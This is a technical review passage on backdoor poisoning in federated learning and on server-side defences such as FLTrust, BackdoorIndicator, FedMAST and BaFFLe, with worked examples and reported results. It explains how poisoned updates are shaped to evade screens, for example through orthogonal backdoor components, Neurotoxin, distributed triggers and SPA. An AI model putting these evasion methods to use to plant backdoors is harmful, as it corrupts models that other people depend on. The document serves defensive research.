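Adding the server update to the average with a trust score of 1, an apparently safe change, let an attack optimised against FLTrust raise the error to 94 per cent. Cao and colleagues explain that the change gives a small trusted set too much weight at the expense of honest devices.

The formula is also undefined if every trust score is 0. In that case, the server in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies its own update. The paper used FLTrust with 1,000 clean images kept from an earlier stage of training.

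### What a trusted reference adds

Other methods compare the devices' updates only with one another. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of devices and $f$ is the largest number of hostile devices the server expects. It keeps only the update with the smallest total. For each parameter, trimmed mean drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values and averages the rest. Clustering methods group similar updates and reject those outside the main group.

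All of these take the majority as the standard, so they fail if the majority is hostile. In the example, dropping the highest and lowest value of each parameter would leave (−6, 3), which has a negative cosine with the server update. FLTrust does better there because it takes the server update as its standard.

The original tests of FLTrust used six datasets and usually between 30 and 100 devices, with up to 400 in one experiment. In the best-known result, the global model was as accurate with 40 to 60 per cent of devices hostile as one trained by plain averaging without an attack. The hostile devices used an adaptive attack on overall accuracy, so this result does not measure resistance to backdoors. The abstract mentions a trusted set of "less than 100" examples, but the main experiments used exactly 100.

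Cao and colleagues tested a backdoor attack separately, with a fifth of the devices hostile in the main comparison. Its success rate under FLTrust was at most 3 per cent on any dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was 2 per cent, compared with 96 per cent under trimmed mean. Under Krum it was 7 per cent, but the model misclassified 44 per cent of ordinary images because Krum discards all but one update in each round. The attackers multiplied their updates by the number of devices, which FLTrust's rescaling undoes, so these results are weak evidence about backdoors that do not depend on large updates.

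Comparison within the group can also fail when most devices are honest. In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) divided CIFAR-10 among 100 devices so that the data were strongly non-IID ($\alpha = 0.2$). Ten devices, one of them hostile, took part in each round. They tested Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one, and FLAME, which combines clustering with added noise. Both methods rejected about 44 per cent of the honest updates and almost none of the poisoned ones.

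Rejecting four of the nine honest updates in every round produces that percentage. It also raises the hostile device's share of the average from a tenth to a sixth. In one test, the attack success rate was 78.3 per cent without a defence, 88.1 per cent with FLAME and 91.3 per cent with Multi-Krum, so both screens helped the attacker. They caught every poisoned update only when the attacker trained more aggressively, which made them stand out.

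A server without a trusted set can use its history of updates accepted in earlier rounds as a further reference. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, compare each update with this history and with the other updates in its round. They report an average attack success rate of 1.51 per cent across six backdoor attacks. A poisoned update accepted by mistake would contaminate the history, so their method adds only the less suspicious updates to it, and none after a suspicious round.

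### Why honest devices score low

An update may have a low cosine only because of where the camera is. Suppose a motorway camera, which sees almost no stop signs, sends the honest update (4, −3). Its cosine with the server update (3, 4) is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so FLTrust discards it, although the oversized hostile update scored 0.28. If the motorway camera is the only one that photographs a particular type of sign, the global model will not learn that sign from the cameras.

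Gaps in the trusted set have the same effect. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the trusted images from a single class of CIFAR-10. When all classes had equal shares, the error under their adaptive attack was 20 per cent. The error rose to 27 per cent when one class made up 40 per cent of the trusted set, and to 68 per cent when that class made up 60 per cent. When its share reached 80 per cent, the error was 90 per cent even without an attack, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

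FLTrust did much worse in a test where the data differed more between devices. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) divided CIFAR-100 among 20 devices, four of them hostile, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Defence | Trusted images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, mean of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 53.3% | 99.3% |
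| FLTrust | 500 | 27.1% | 92.8% |

FLTrust halved the accuracy and barely hindered the backdoors. Compared with the original tests, there were ten times as many classes as in CIFAR-10, the devices differed more from one another, and each device trained for two passes over its data per round, whereas Cao and colleagues allowed one training step. Kim and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered most. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, found that FLTrust also failed to stop strong backdoors in two of three network-traffic datasets, so the failure is not limited to photographs.

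An update's length can also be a misleading sign of whether its device is honest. FLTrust enlarges short updates because Cao and colleagues expected them to come mostly from honest devices. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a non-IID test with one attacker among 100 devices. The attacker's updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones, and the honest devices with the longest updates were the most likely to be falsely flagged as attackers. FLTrust's rescaling would have strengthened the attacker's updates relative to those devices' updates.

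A second measurement may help distinguish an unusual device from a hostile one. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) scores each device's model both by its errors on the server's validation data and by its counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would change its answer. The reasoning is that an honest device whose data are missing from the validation set should score badly only on errors, while an attacker should look unusual on both. If the motorway camera scored badly only on errors, that would be a reason to take trusted photographs at its location before excluding it.

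### Testing what a returned model does

A backdoor may barely change an update's direction and still change the model's output on certain inputs. The server can look for that change in output directly, but because it does not know the trigger, it needs a test that responds to backdoors in general.

Li and Dai's method, BackdoorIndicator, relies on an interaction between backdoors. A model normally forgets a backdoor once training on it stops, but a later backdoor with the same target class helps to preserve the earlier one, even if its trigger is different. The server therefore plants a harmless task of its own and checks which devices preserve it:

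1. Collect images that have nothing to do with the real task, known as out-of-distribution data, and give each one a random label from the real task. The city might label photographs of furniture "stop" or "speed limit".
2. Train the global model on these images, with a penalty for moving far from its previous parameters, and send it to the cameras.
3. When the updated models return, measure their accuracy on the planted images separately for each label.
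4. Reject a model if its accuracy for any label exceeds a threshold, which was 95 per cent for CIFAR-10.

Honest training erases the planted task because the camera's images don't reinforce it. Backdoor training tends to preserve accuracy on the planted images that carry the attacker's target label, because triggered images are also unlike ordinary members of that class. The label whose planted images have the highest accuracy after training is therefore a clue to the attacker's target. The server needs only a secret planted set for this check, not images of road signs.

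In 48 attack settings on CIFAR-10, with one hostile device in each round, BackdoorIndicator caught between 16.8 and 99.2 per cent of the poisoned updates. It did worst when an attack began early in training. The attack success rate never exceeded 34.2 per cent, but the method also rejected between 15.0 and 41.4 per cent of honest updates. Even at the lowest rejection rate, a round with nine honest cameras would lose more than one honest update on average.

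The planted data affect false alarms more than detection. With 800 photographs from CIFAR-100, the method caught 95.6 per cent of poisoned updates and wrongly rejected 22.4 per cent of honest ones. With random noise instead of photographs, it caught 90.0 per cent of poisoned updates but wrongly rejected 41.3 per cent of honest ones. With 100 photographs, it wrongly rejected 53.2 per cent of honest updates.

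In *Coward*, Li and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to networks often assigning unfamiliar images confidently to one class. If a camera's model calls nearly every piece of furniture a speed-limit sign, it will give the expected answer for nearly all the planted images with that label, and the server will reject it. Cameras that see mostly one kind of sign are probably the most prone to this. *Coward* reverses the test by having the server plant its own backdoor and suspect the devices that erase it, because a new and different backdoor tends to suppress an older one. An honest device's overconfident answers then help it pass.

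An attacker who knows about BackdoorIndicator can try to make the model forget the planted task before adding the backdoor. Li and Dai found that this reduced detection to 53.0 per cent and raised the attack success rate to 39.1 per cent. Making the model forget the task requires a large change to the model, so they limited the length of updates. This raised detection to 75.3 per cent and reduced the attack success rate to 9.9 per cent.

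SURA, the detector that Kim and colleagues propose, needs ten trusted images of the real task. For each device, the server applies the update to the global model, mixes in a little of the round's average, and then trains the resulting model for 12 steps to increase its loss on the ten images. It rejects devices whose loss rises much more than the median. In the test where FLTrust failed with 500 images, SURA held the mean attack success rate to 0.53 per cent, rejecting 95.2 per cent of hostile updates and 1.65 per cent of honest ones. Three other random sets of ten images gave similar results.

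How the server uses its trusted images can therefore matter more than how many it has. But SURA's success also depends on its settings. When Kim and colleagues used the same settings on CIFAR-10 with a different network, the mean attack success rate was 26.1 per cent. SURA also needs a majority of devices to be honest, because it tests each update on the ten images but uses the other devices to set the standard for passing.

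### Probing a spoofing detector on drones

GPS spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver report the wrong position. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) simulated ten drones that jointly train a spoofing detector. Each record contained ten measurements of signal quality. Two compromised drones altered some of their spoofed records, setting one measurement to a value typical of authentic signals and labelling the records "authentic". They also enlarged their model updates.

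The server does not know which measurement carries the trigger, but there are few enough to try all the plausible ones. It takes the spoofed records in its trusted set and makes eight copies, one for each measurement that helps to distinguish spoofed from authentic signals. In each copy, it overwrites that measurement with a typical authentic value. It then records the share $d_{i,f}$ of the records in copy $f$ that drone $i$'s model still recognises as spoofed. The drone's suspicion score is its largest shortfall from the other drones:

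$$s_i=\max_f\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{m_f-d_{i,f}}{\mathrm{MAD}_f+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $m_f$ is the median share among the drones, $\mathrm{MAD}_f$ is their median distance from it, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the median drone recognises 60 per cent of the records, $\mathrm{MAD}_f$ is 2 points, and a compromised drone recognises 30 per cent, the compromised drone's score is 15. A drone's weight falls rapidly once its score exceeds 2. The server then takes the median of the weighted updates for each parameter, which limits the effect of any remaining outliers.

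The table shows how many percentage points higher each attack success rate was than that of an honestly trained model. For Multi-Krum, "caught" means left out of the average, and for the other methods it means given less than half an equal share of the weight.

| Method | Rise in attack success rate | Compromised drones caught | Server time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 24.2 | – | 1.0 ms |
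| Trimmed mean | 7.9 | – | 1.4 ms |
| Median alone | 6.5 | – | 0.9 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 0.6 | 100% | 1.4 ms |
| FLTrust | 7.9 | 84.7% | 204.4 ms |
| Probing and median | −2.7 | 100% | 38.6 ms |

Multi-Krum did nearly as well as probing in a small fraction of the time, but the server had configured it for two attackers. With four attackers and the same setting, the attack success rate rose by 28.4 points. Probing does not require this setting, and it kept the rise to 1.1 points or less with one to four attackers.

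The detector was poor even with honest training. It classified 71.1 per cent of records correctly, while always answering "authentic" would have been correct for about 60 per cent, and it missed 63.7 per cent of the spoofed records that carried the trigger. The probes also used the same replacement value as the attack, which made the server's task easier. Screening would be harder for images, because nobody can try every possible sticker.

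The method needs little trusted data. When Jedrzejczak and colleagues cut the trusted set from 6,000 records to 600, the server still caught the compromised drones in every round, and the attack success rate hardly changed. When they flipped 30 per cent of the trusted set's labels, the server caught the compromised drones 83.3 per cent of the time. The method probably tolerates wrong labels because the server checks every drone against the same trusted data, so a wrong label lowers all their results and much of the error cancels out.

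Server time per round rose from 38.6 milliseconds with ten drones to 139.1 with forty. At that rate, the server would need about two seconds per round for 500 devices. But the model had only 3,329 parameters, and an image classifier would take far longer to test.

The probes worked poorly on non-IID data. When the share of spoofed records varied between drones from 19 to 59 per cent, the server caught the compromised drones only 8 per cent of the time. When it varied from 12 to 72 per cent, the server never caught them and gave them slightly more than an equal share of the weight. The honest drones' results on the probes now differed more from one another, which enlarged the divisor in the suspicion score. If the typical distance from the median is 15 points instead of 2, the drone that scored 15 in the earlier example scores only 2 and keeps its full weight. The median step still limited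 the rise in the attack success rate to 6.5 and 10.0 points in the two tests, but it did almost as well without the probes, at 7.1 and 10.5 points.

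## Poisoned updates that resemble honest ones

FLTrust rescales every update to the same length and favours updates that point in roughly the same direction as the server's own. An attacker can work within both rules by sending an update that trains the model on its intended task and also plants a backdoor.

### A backdoor at right angles to the server update

The server update is again (3, 4), which has length 5. If the change that plants the backdoor is (−4, 3), which has the same length and is at right angles to the server update, a hostile camera can send the sum of the two, (−1, 7). The cosine between this sum and the server update is 25 / (5 × 7.07) = 0.71, whereas the honest motorway camera's update of (4, −3) scored 0. FLTrust then shrinks the hostile update to (−0.71, 4.95), which is 71 per cent of the server update plus 71 per cent of the backdoor change.

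If the backdoor part is $r$ times as long as the server update, the trust score is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and after rescaling, the backdoor part is $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times the allowed length.

| Backdoor part, relative to server update | Trust score | Backdoor part after rescaling | Score × backdoor part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
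| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The last column determines the damage, because FLTrust multiplies each rescaled update by its score. The column's maximum is 0.5, so the rule limits what one camera can do in one round. If nine honest cameras score 0.5 each, the weights add up to 5.21, including the hostile camera's 0.71, and the hostile camera moves the model in the backdoor direction by about a tenth of the server update's length. Ten such rounds would add up to nearly the length of a full server update, unless honest training reverses the change.

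A trusted set without triggers cannot reveal the backdoor part. If the server takes a single training step of size $\eta$, its update is $g_0 = -\eta\nabla L(w)$, where $L$ is the loss on the trusted images. Adding a small change $b$ at right angles to $g_0$ then leaves that loss almost unchanged:

$$L(w+b)-L(w)\approx \nabla L(w)\cdot b=-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,g_0\cdot b=0$$

The trusted images contain no stickers, so they don't show how the model should treat stickered signs. The city would have to guess which sticker the attacker used, but if it added correctly labeled images of stop signs with that sticker, the server update would counteract the backdoor and the hostile camera's score would fall.

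The server can't simply reject updates with a large component perpendicular to its own update either, because honest updates can have one. If an honest camera's update has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the server's, its perpendicular component is 87 per cent as long as the whole update.

Lian and colleagues tested FLTrust against backdoor updates that the attackers had not enlarged, with four of 100 devices hostile. On handwritten digits, FLTrust accepted 11.9 per cent of the poisoned updates, and the attack success rate was 0.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 63.5 per cent, and the success rate was 20.6 per cent. Lian and colleagues did not measure the angle of the backdoor part, but the CIFAR-10 result is what we would expect from the geometry.

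### Training under a closeness constraint

The earliest of these strategies, from 2018, removes the distance or angle that a detector measures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the hostile model with a penalty for looking abnormal to the server's detector, which they assumed the attacker knew. They report that these models evaded detectors based on cosine similarity. One hostile participant, selected for one round, raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100 per cent, though it then gradually declined. The attack benefited from the wide variation among honest updates, because a server must accept unusual models to learn from unusual data.

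That single-round success relied on multiplying the update by 100, which a limit on the update's length prevents. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes this defence, called norm clipping, and an attack that trains the update to stay within the limit. A limit hinders some backdoors more than others. To make a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3. When the rarer word "tastes" replaced "is", 26.7 was enough.

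These results are now out of date. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested training within a length limit with one attacker among 100 devices, and the server selected the attacker about ten times. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 67.3 per cent without a defence, but below 1 per cent under both Multi-Krum and FLAME.

### Rare inputs

An attacker can also choose a backdoor that training on honest data is unlikely to remove. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes edge-case backdoors, which target very rare natural inputs that the model would otherwise classify correctly. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck". CIFAR-10 contains no such planes, so the honest devices had no correctly labelled examples to counter the error.

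Wang and colleagues planted these backdoors by controlling 0.5 to 1 per cent of devices. When the attacker also limited the update's length, the attack got past all five defences the researchers tested, none of which used a trusted set. The attack weakened when honest devices held some of the rare images with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of those images.

Rejecting unusual updates also excluded honest devices with unusual data. When the attacker and ten honest devices each held some of the airline photographs, Krum never selected any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted the honest devices, but only when several of them appeared in the same round.

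Wang and colleagues also proved that backdoors can exist wherever adversarial examples do. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model misclassify it. Suppose a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ is enough to produce the attacker's label for every rare input in a set $D_{\text{edge}}$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the activations that enter one layer, with a row for each clean and each rare example, and let $\rho$ be its smallest singular value. If the rows are linearly independent, the layer's weights $W$ can be replaced by weights $W'$ that produce the attacker's labels on the rare inputs and the original outputs on the clean ones, with

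$$\lVert W'-W\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

So if small input changes can fool a model, a small weight change may be enough to give it a backdoor. But the theorem assumes that the rows are independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. A layer with 512 inputs cannot meet that condition for 50,000 images. The theorem also doesn't show whether an attacker's new weights could survive averaging and honest training.

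Deciding whether a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, matches a given correct function on every input is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can do this for every network, though many particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

The second is that two functions can differ only in a region so small that a search is very unlikely to find it. For example, one function could be zero everywhere and the other positive only where the $n$ input values, each between 0 and 1, average more than 3/4. (The paper's proof sketch uses 1/2, but half of all inputs exceed that.) The share of uniformly random inputs in this region is at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about $10^{-167}$ for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Everywhere else the functions and their gradients are identical, so gradients cannot guide a search towards the region. Photographs are not uniformly random and trained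 networks are rarely so flat, so practical searches can do better than this example suggests.

### Parameters that honest devices seldom change

Most of an honest update's length comes from a small share of the parameters. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) introduced Neurotoxin, an attack that plants the backdoor in the other parameters. If honest updates are close to zero there, the backdoor part is nearly at right angles to them, much as in the two-parameter example.

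The attacker benefits mainly because the backdoor lasts longer, as later honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. In a word-prediction task with norm clipping, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50 per cent 11 rounds after the attacker left, while a Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50 per cent for 67 rounds. Zhang and colleagues say that, across ten tasks, Neurotoxin usually doubles how long a backdoor lasts.

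Neurotoxin performed less well in later tests. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time without a defence, compared with 67.0 per cent for an ordinary backdoor. Multi-Krum and FLAME each reduced Neurotoxin's success rate to 0.2 per cent. Lian and colleagues' adaptation of Neurotoxin also did no better than an ordinary single attacker, though they caution that the original might if tuned.

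### Distributed triggers and decoys

In 2020, Xie and colleagues published the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger among the hostile devices. Its supposed advantage is that no single update contains the whole backdoor.

In a November 2026 systematisation, Lian and colleagues reproduced the original experiment, in which attackers inject enlarged updates one after another. After 100 further honest rounds, four attackers with trigger fragments retained 8.5 percentage points more attack success than one attacker who injected the full trigger once, which matches the original claim. But four attackers who each used the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than the attacker who injected once, and one attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

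Splitting the trigger helped the attackers when the fragments were far apart. On CIFAR-10, with the number of attackers and their poisoned samples held constant, it raised attack success after 100 honest rounds by 16.6 points when the fragments were in the image's four corners, but lowered it by 9.6 points when they were close together. With close fragments, splitting also did not make updates harder to screen. FLTrust accepted 58.2 per cent of the updates with fragments, a slightly smaller share than with the full trigger, and the attack success rate was only 6.6 per cent.

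The number of attackers per round may also explain why FLAME's results against DBA differ so much. FLAME held the attack success rate to 8.8 per cent in Lian and colleagues' test, where each round had ten of the 100 devices taking part and an average of 0.4 hostile devices. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian and colleagues put four hostile devices among the ten in a round, and the rate was 89.5 per cent.

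3DFed, a 2023 attack that coordinates hostile devices, adds noise to disguise their updates, includes decoy models, and adjusts itself according to whether the server seems to have accepted earlier updates. A screen that looks for the most suspicious group may reject the decoys and keep the updates that carry the backdoor. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, with three hostile devices per round, 3DFed succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time against FLAME and 99.0 per cent against AlignIns, a 2025 screen that examines the direction of updates. AlignIns accepted 28 per cent of the hostile updates and rejected 52 per cent of the honest ones.

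### A trigger that blends into the target class

SPA hides the backdoor from screens that examine a network's internal features. It trains the model to represent triggered images much like ordinary images of the target class. The trigger it uses already pushes the current global model towards that class.

Zhu and colleagues tested SPA in the same setting as the older attacks. The table shows percentage attack success rates on CIFAR-10. A3FL, a 2023 attack, also optimises its trigger.

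| Attack | No defence | BackdoorIndicator | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training within a length limit | 67.3 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Neurotoxin | 63.8 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A3FL | 98.9 | 53.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| SPA | 99.9 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

SPA succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time against all six defences on three datasets, one of which consists of German traffic signs. BackdoorIndicator relies on triggered images differing from ordinary members of the target class, and SPA removes that difference. On traffic signs, BackdoorIndicator also failed against older attacks. Training within a length limit succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time, and Neurotoxin 88.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues used random noise for BackdoorIndicator's planted images, which Li and Dai had found to work less well than photographs.

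Some of SPA's success may not come from a backdoor. Its trigger exploits weaknesses that the global model already has, so the same pattern might fool an honestly trained model part of the time. The comparison of attacks does not include an honestly trained model as a baseline. The trigger is also a computed pattern of pixels, which would probably be harder to reproduce on a real sign than a sticker would be. FLTrust was not among the six defences, but its rule does not use internal features, and the geometric argument also applies to SPA.

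### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who keeps a poisoned update close to honest ones usually weakens the backdoor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image tests, the attacker trained with a low learning rate to keep the hostile model near the global one, and backdoor accuracy dropped in the rounds after the attack, then recovered. A higher rate would have prevented the drop but made the model more conspicuous.

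Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, built a defence on this trade-off. They describe an attack by $\delta$, the distance between the average hostile update and the average honest one. Screens that reject outliers or limit their influence work when $\delta$ exceeds some value $\delta_1$. Fine-tuning the combined model on clean data removes backdoors with $\delta$ below some value $\delta_2$. An attacker who faces both defences can succeed only in the gap

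$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

and the gap disappears if $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences achieve this.

They first tested each defence alone against an attacker who knew its algorithm, its settings and every honest update in the round. A defence counts as broken if the attack success rate exceeds 50 per cent. With 20 devices training on CIFAR-10, between one and four hostile devices broke all seven defences. They then added fine-tuning to the screens.

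| Screen | Hostile devices needed to break it alone | Attack success rate after adding fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 13.7% with 8 hostile |
| Krum | 1 | 26.9% with 8 hostile |
| Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance | 4 | 35.5% with 8 hostile |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 67.9% with 4 hostile |
| Median of means, which takes the median of group averages | 2 | 84.7% with 2 hostile |

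The first three combinations withstood the attack when 8 of 20 devices were hostile, even with non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$). Fine-tuning alone had failed against a single hostile device, so neither half of the defence was enough on its own. Norm clipping and the median of means gained less from fine-tuning. The median of means limits the shift in each parameter, but Fenaux and colleagues explain that many small shifts in the attacker's direction add up to a large change.

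The three successful combinations need 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than one device held. With 8 devices hostile, they lowered accuracy on ordinary images to between 74.9 and 79.6 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for undefended training. The standard for success was lenient, since a traffic-sign classifier that gives 35.5 per cent of stickered signs the attacker's chosen label would count as defended.

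The theory also does not account for direction. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack against a screen is also the best attack against that screen combined with fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker does best with the largest $\delta$ that the screen will accept. But Neurotoxin made backdoors last longer under the same limit on length, so one backdoor can survive further training better than another of equal size. An attacker who chose the direction to survive fine-tuning might do better than those in the tests. Neurotoxin itself did not, since the three combinations held it below 4 per cent, but it was not adapted to them. Fenaux and colleagues did not test SPA or FLTrust.

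The researchers assume an attacker far stronger than most real ones. Even to make one device in 20 hostile, an attacker would have to control 25 of the city's 500 cameras, and a camera thief would not normally see the honest updates before sending a poisoned one. Since the researchers wanted a defence that holds in the worst case, the successes of the combined defences are more informative than the failures of the single ones.

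### Inconsistencies that remain

A disguise may also leave traces of its own. FedMAST, Subramanian and colleagues' defence, looks for combinations of measurements that honest training seldom produces. For example, an update may stay close to earlier honest ones overall while concentrating its change in the network's last layers. The server expresses each measurement as a number of typical deviations from the round's median, $z_a$ and $z_b$, and scores the pair by

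$$\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$$

Two measurements that are each 2.5 deviations from the median give a joint score of 3.5. FedMAST combines four such pairs with 22 individual measurements and a record of earlier updates. It normally rejects an update when at least two of three tests flag it. A separate test checks each device's updates over several rounds for a slow drift in their structure.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ten devices in each round. BC-Layers concentrates the backdoor in the few layers that matter most for making it work, and LGA aligns poisoned updates with honest ones layer by layer.

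| Attack | Hostile devices per round | Attack success rate, rival screen | Attack success rate, FedMAST | Honest updates FedMAST rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrained training | 1 | 85.7% (trimmed mean) | 2.6% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 94.4% (trimmed mean) | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 100.0% (Multi-Krum) | 1.0% | 15.4% |
| LGA | 3 | 94.7% (FLAME) | 1.6% | 23.8% |
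| DBA | 4 | 89.5% (FLAME) | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 85.3% (FLAME) | 1.2% | 9.8% |

The first two rows compare the method with weak defences. Trimmed mean failed to stop Neurotoxin, but Multi-Krum had stopped it in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The LGA result is stronger evidence for the method. Each single-round test flagged at most 1.8 per cent of LGA's updates, while the drift test flagged 89.0 per cent. Removing the drift test raised the attack success rate from 1.2 to 24.1 per cent. Tracking updates across rounds can therefore detect an attacker who imitates honest directions in every round.

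Subramanian and colleagues also wrote an attack specifically against FedMAST. It reduced the differences in size, direction and layer concentration that FedMAST checks, but reduced them less whenever the backdoor became too weak. The attack succeeded 26.2 per cent of the time against FLAME but only 0.9 per cent against FedMAST, which rejected every hostile update. The attacker knew FedMAST's method but not its thresholds or stored history. Subramanian and colleagues did not test SPA, and they leave attackers who optimise directly against the drift test, or who return under new identities, for future work.

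The false alarms fall mostly on a few devices. Across the six experiments, FedMAST rejected 13.5 per cent of honest updates overall but 69.2 per cent of those from the five worst-affected devices. In the city, these devices might be the cameras with the most unusual views.

The main tests gave FedMAST a record of 50 earlier rounds without an attack, which is itself a clean reference. In a test without that record, the server accepted hostile updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate reached about 20 per cent. The server rejected all 98 remaining hostile updates from the third round on. The attackers in that test used constrained training, which is easier to detect than LGA. In another test, FedMAST had the record, but five of the ten devices in each round were LGA attackers, and the attack success rate reached 14.3 per cent in the last round.

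## Checking the combined model against earlier or parallel models

A server can screen updates only if it can read them individually. If the city uses secure aggregation, its server can read only their sum, and if it buys a finished model, it gets no updates. In either case, the city can still inspect the model and compare it with earlier versions, models trained in parallel, or clean models trained for a similar purpose.

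### Devices that vote on each new model

The server may have few labelled images for such a test, but the devices have many. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, therefore ask devices to test the combined model on their own data. Each round works as follows:

1. The server combines the updates into a new model and picks ten devices at random.
2. It sends them the new model and the last 21 models it accepted.
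3. Each device runs all these models on its own images. For every class, it records what share of its images belong to that class and are misclassified, and what share the model wrongly assigns to that class.
4. The device calculates how these shares changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, every change consists of 20 numbers.
5. It votes "poisoned" if the latest change is more isolated from earlier changes than those of recently accepted models were.
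6. If enough devices vote "poisoned", the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

Suppose a camera has 200 images. The previous model misclassified 4 of its stop signs (2 per cent of the images), and the new one misclassifies 10 (5 per cent). If this share changed by less than one percentage point in each earlier round, the camera will probably vote "poisoned".

Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices and on handwritten characters (the FEMNIST dataset) with 3,550. One attacker replaced the whole global model in a single round, using the 2018 method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. With a quorum of five votes, the devices caught every poisoned model and rejected 2 to 4 per cent of clean ones on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When only the server tested the CIFAR-10 models, using its small share of the data, it also caught every attack but rejected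 11 to 19 per cent of clean models.

These results are less conclusive than they look. Each setting involved at most 15 poisoned models, and a method that misses 18 per cent of attacks still has a 5 per cent chance of catching 15 in a row. The results also depended heavily on how many earlier changes the devices looked back over, and Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing how 10 and 30 performed. With 10, the devices missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with 30 they missed 20 to 60 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10.

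The FEMNIST attack was also easy to see, because it made the model misclassify an entire class. The CIFAR-10 attack was subtler. It made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voting devices had such images, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects on other images. The size of such side effects varies by trigger, as it did in *BadNets*. If a backdoor had no side effects on clean images, the devices could not detect it.

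An adaptive attacker can try to remove the side effects of poisoning by testing the model on its own images before submitting it. Andreina and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who knew the detection method and its settings. Checks by the server alone missed a third of the attacks in two of three settings. Checks by the devices alone missed 11 per cent in one setting, and checks by the devices and server together missed none. The attacker could not check for side effects on data it had never seen. The reported rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each is probably based on only about nine attempts.

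At 10 megabytes per model, the method requires sending about 200 megabytes to each voting device for the model history alone. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 megabytes.

### Lying voters

Hostile devices can also vote, calling a clean model poisoned to block training or a poisoned model clean to protect it. The quorum must exceed the number of hostile devices, so that they cannot block a clean round by themselves, but it must be low enough for the honest devices that notice an attack to reach.

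In the adaptive tests, up to half the voters failed to notice the poison. If two of ten voters are liars and half of the eight honest ones notice an attack, a quorum of three or four works, but the quorum of five used in the main tests would let the attack through. With three liars, the quorum must be at least four, but only three or four of the seven honest voters would notice the attack. Andreina and colleagues put the limit at 3.3 liars in ten. Their calculation accounts for honest voters that miss an attack but not for those that raise false alarms, so the practical limit is probably lower.

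Random selection makes it hard, but not impossible, for a small group of hostile devices to dominate a vote. If 25 of the city's 500 cameras are hostile, three or more of the ten voters will be hostile in about 1 per cent of rounds. Training can take thousands of rounds, so this could happen repeatedly.

### A poisoned history

BaFFLe treats recently accepted models as clean. To test what happens when they are not, Andreina and colleagues poisoned the model at rounds 100 and 300 and switched the defence on only after round 500. The devices still caught all but one of the later attacks. However, the early backdoors had disappeared almost at once, because a model changes quickly early in training. The test therefore does not cover a backdoor that lasts, such as those planted by Neurotoxin, or one that grows slowly while the defence is running.

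Slow growth in errors is a particular problem because each device compares changes between successive models, and a small, steady rise looks normal in every round. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes POTS, a method that looks for unusual drift between saved versions of a language model, because it can accept early poisoning as normal.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) describes a simpler method with the same weakness. Devices report only the new model's loss on their data, and the server returns to the last approved model if the average loss is more than 1.25 times that model's. Since each approved model sets the standard for the next, the loss could nearly double in three rounds without a rejection.

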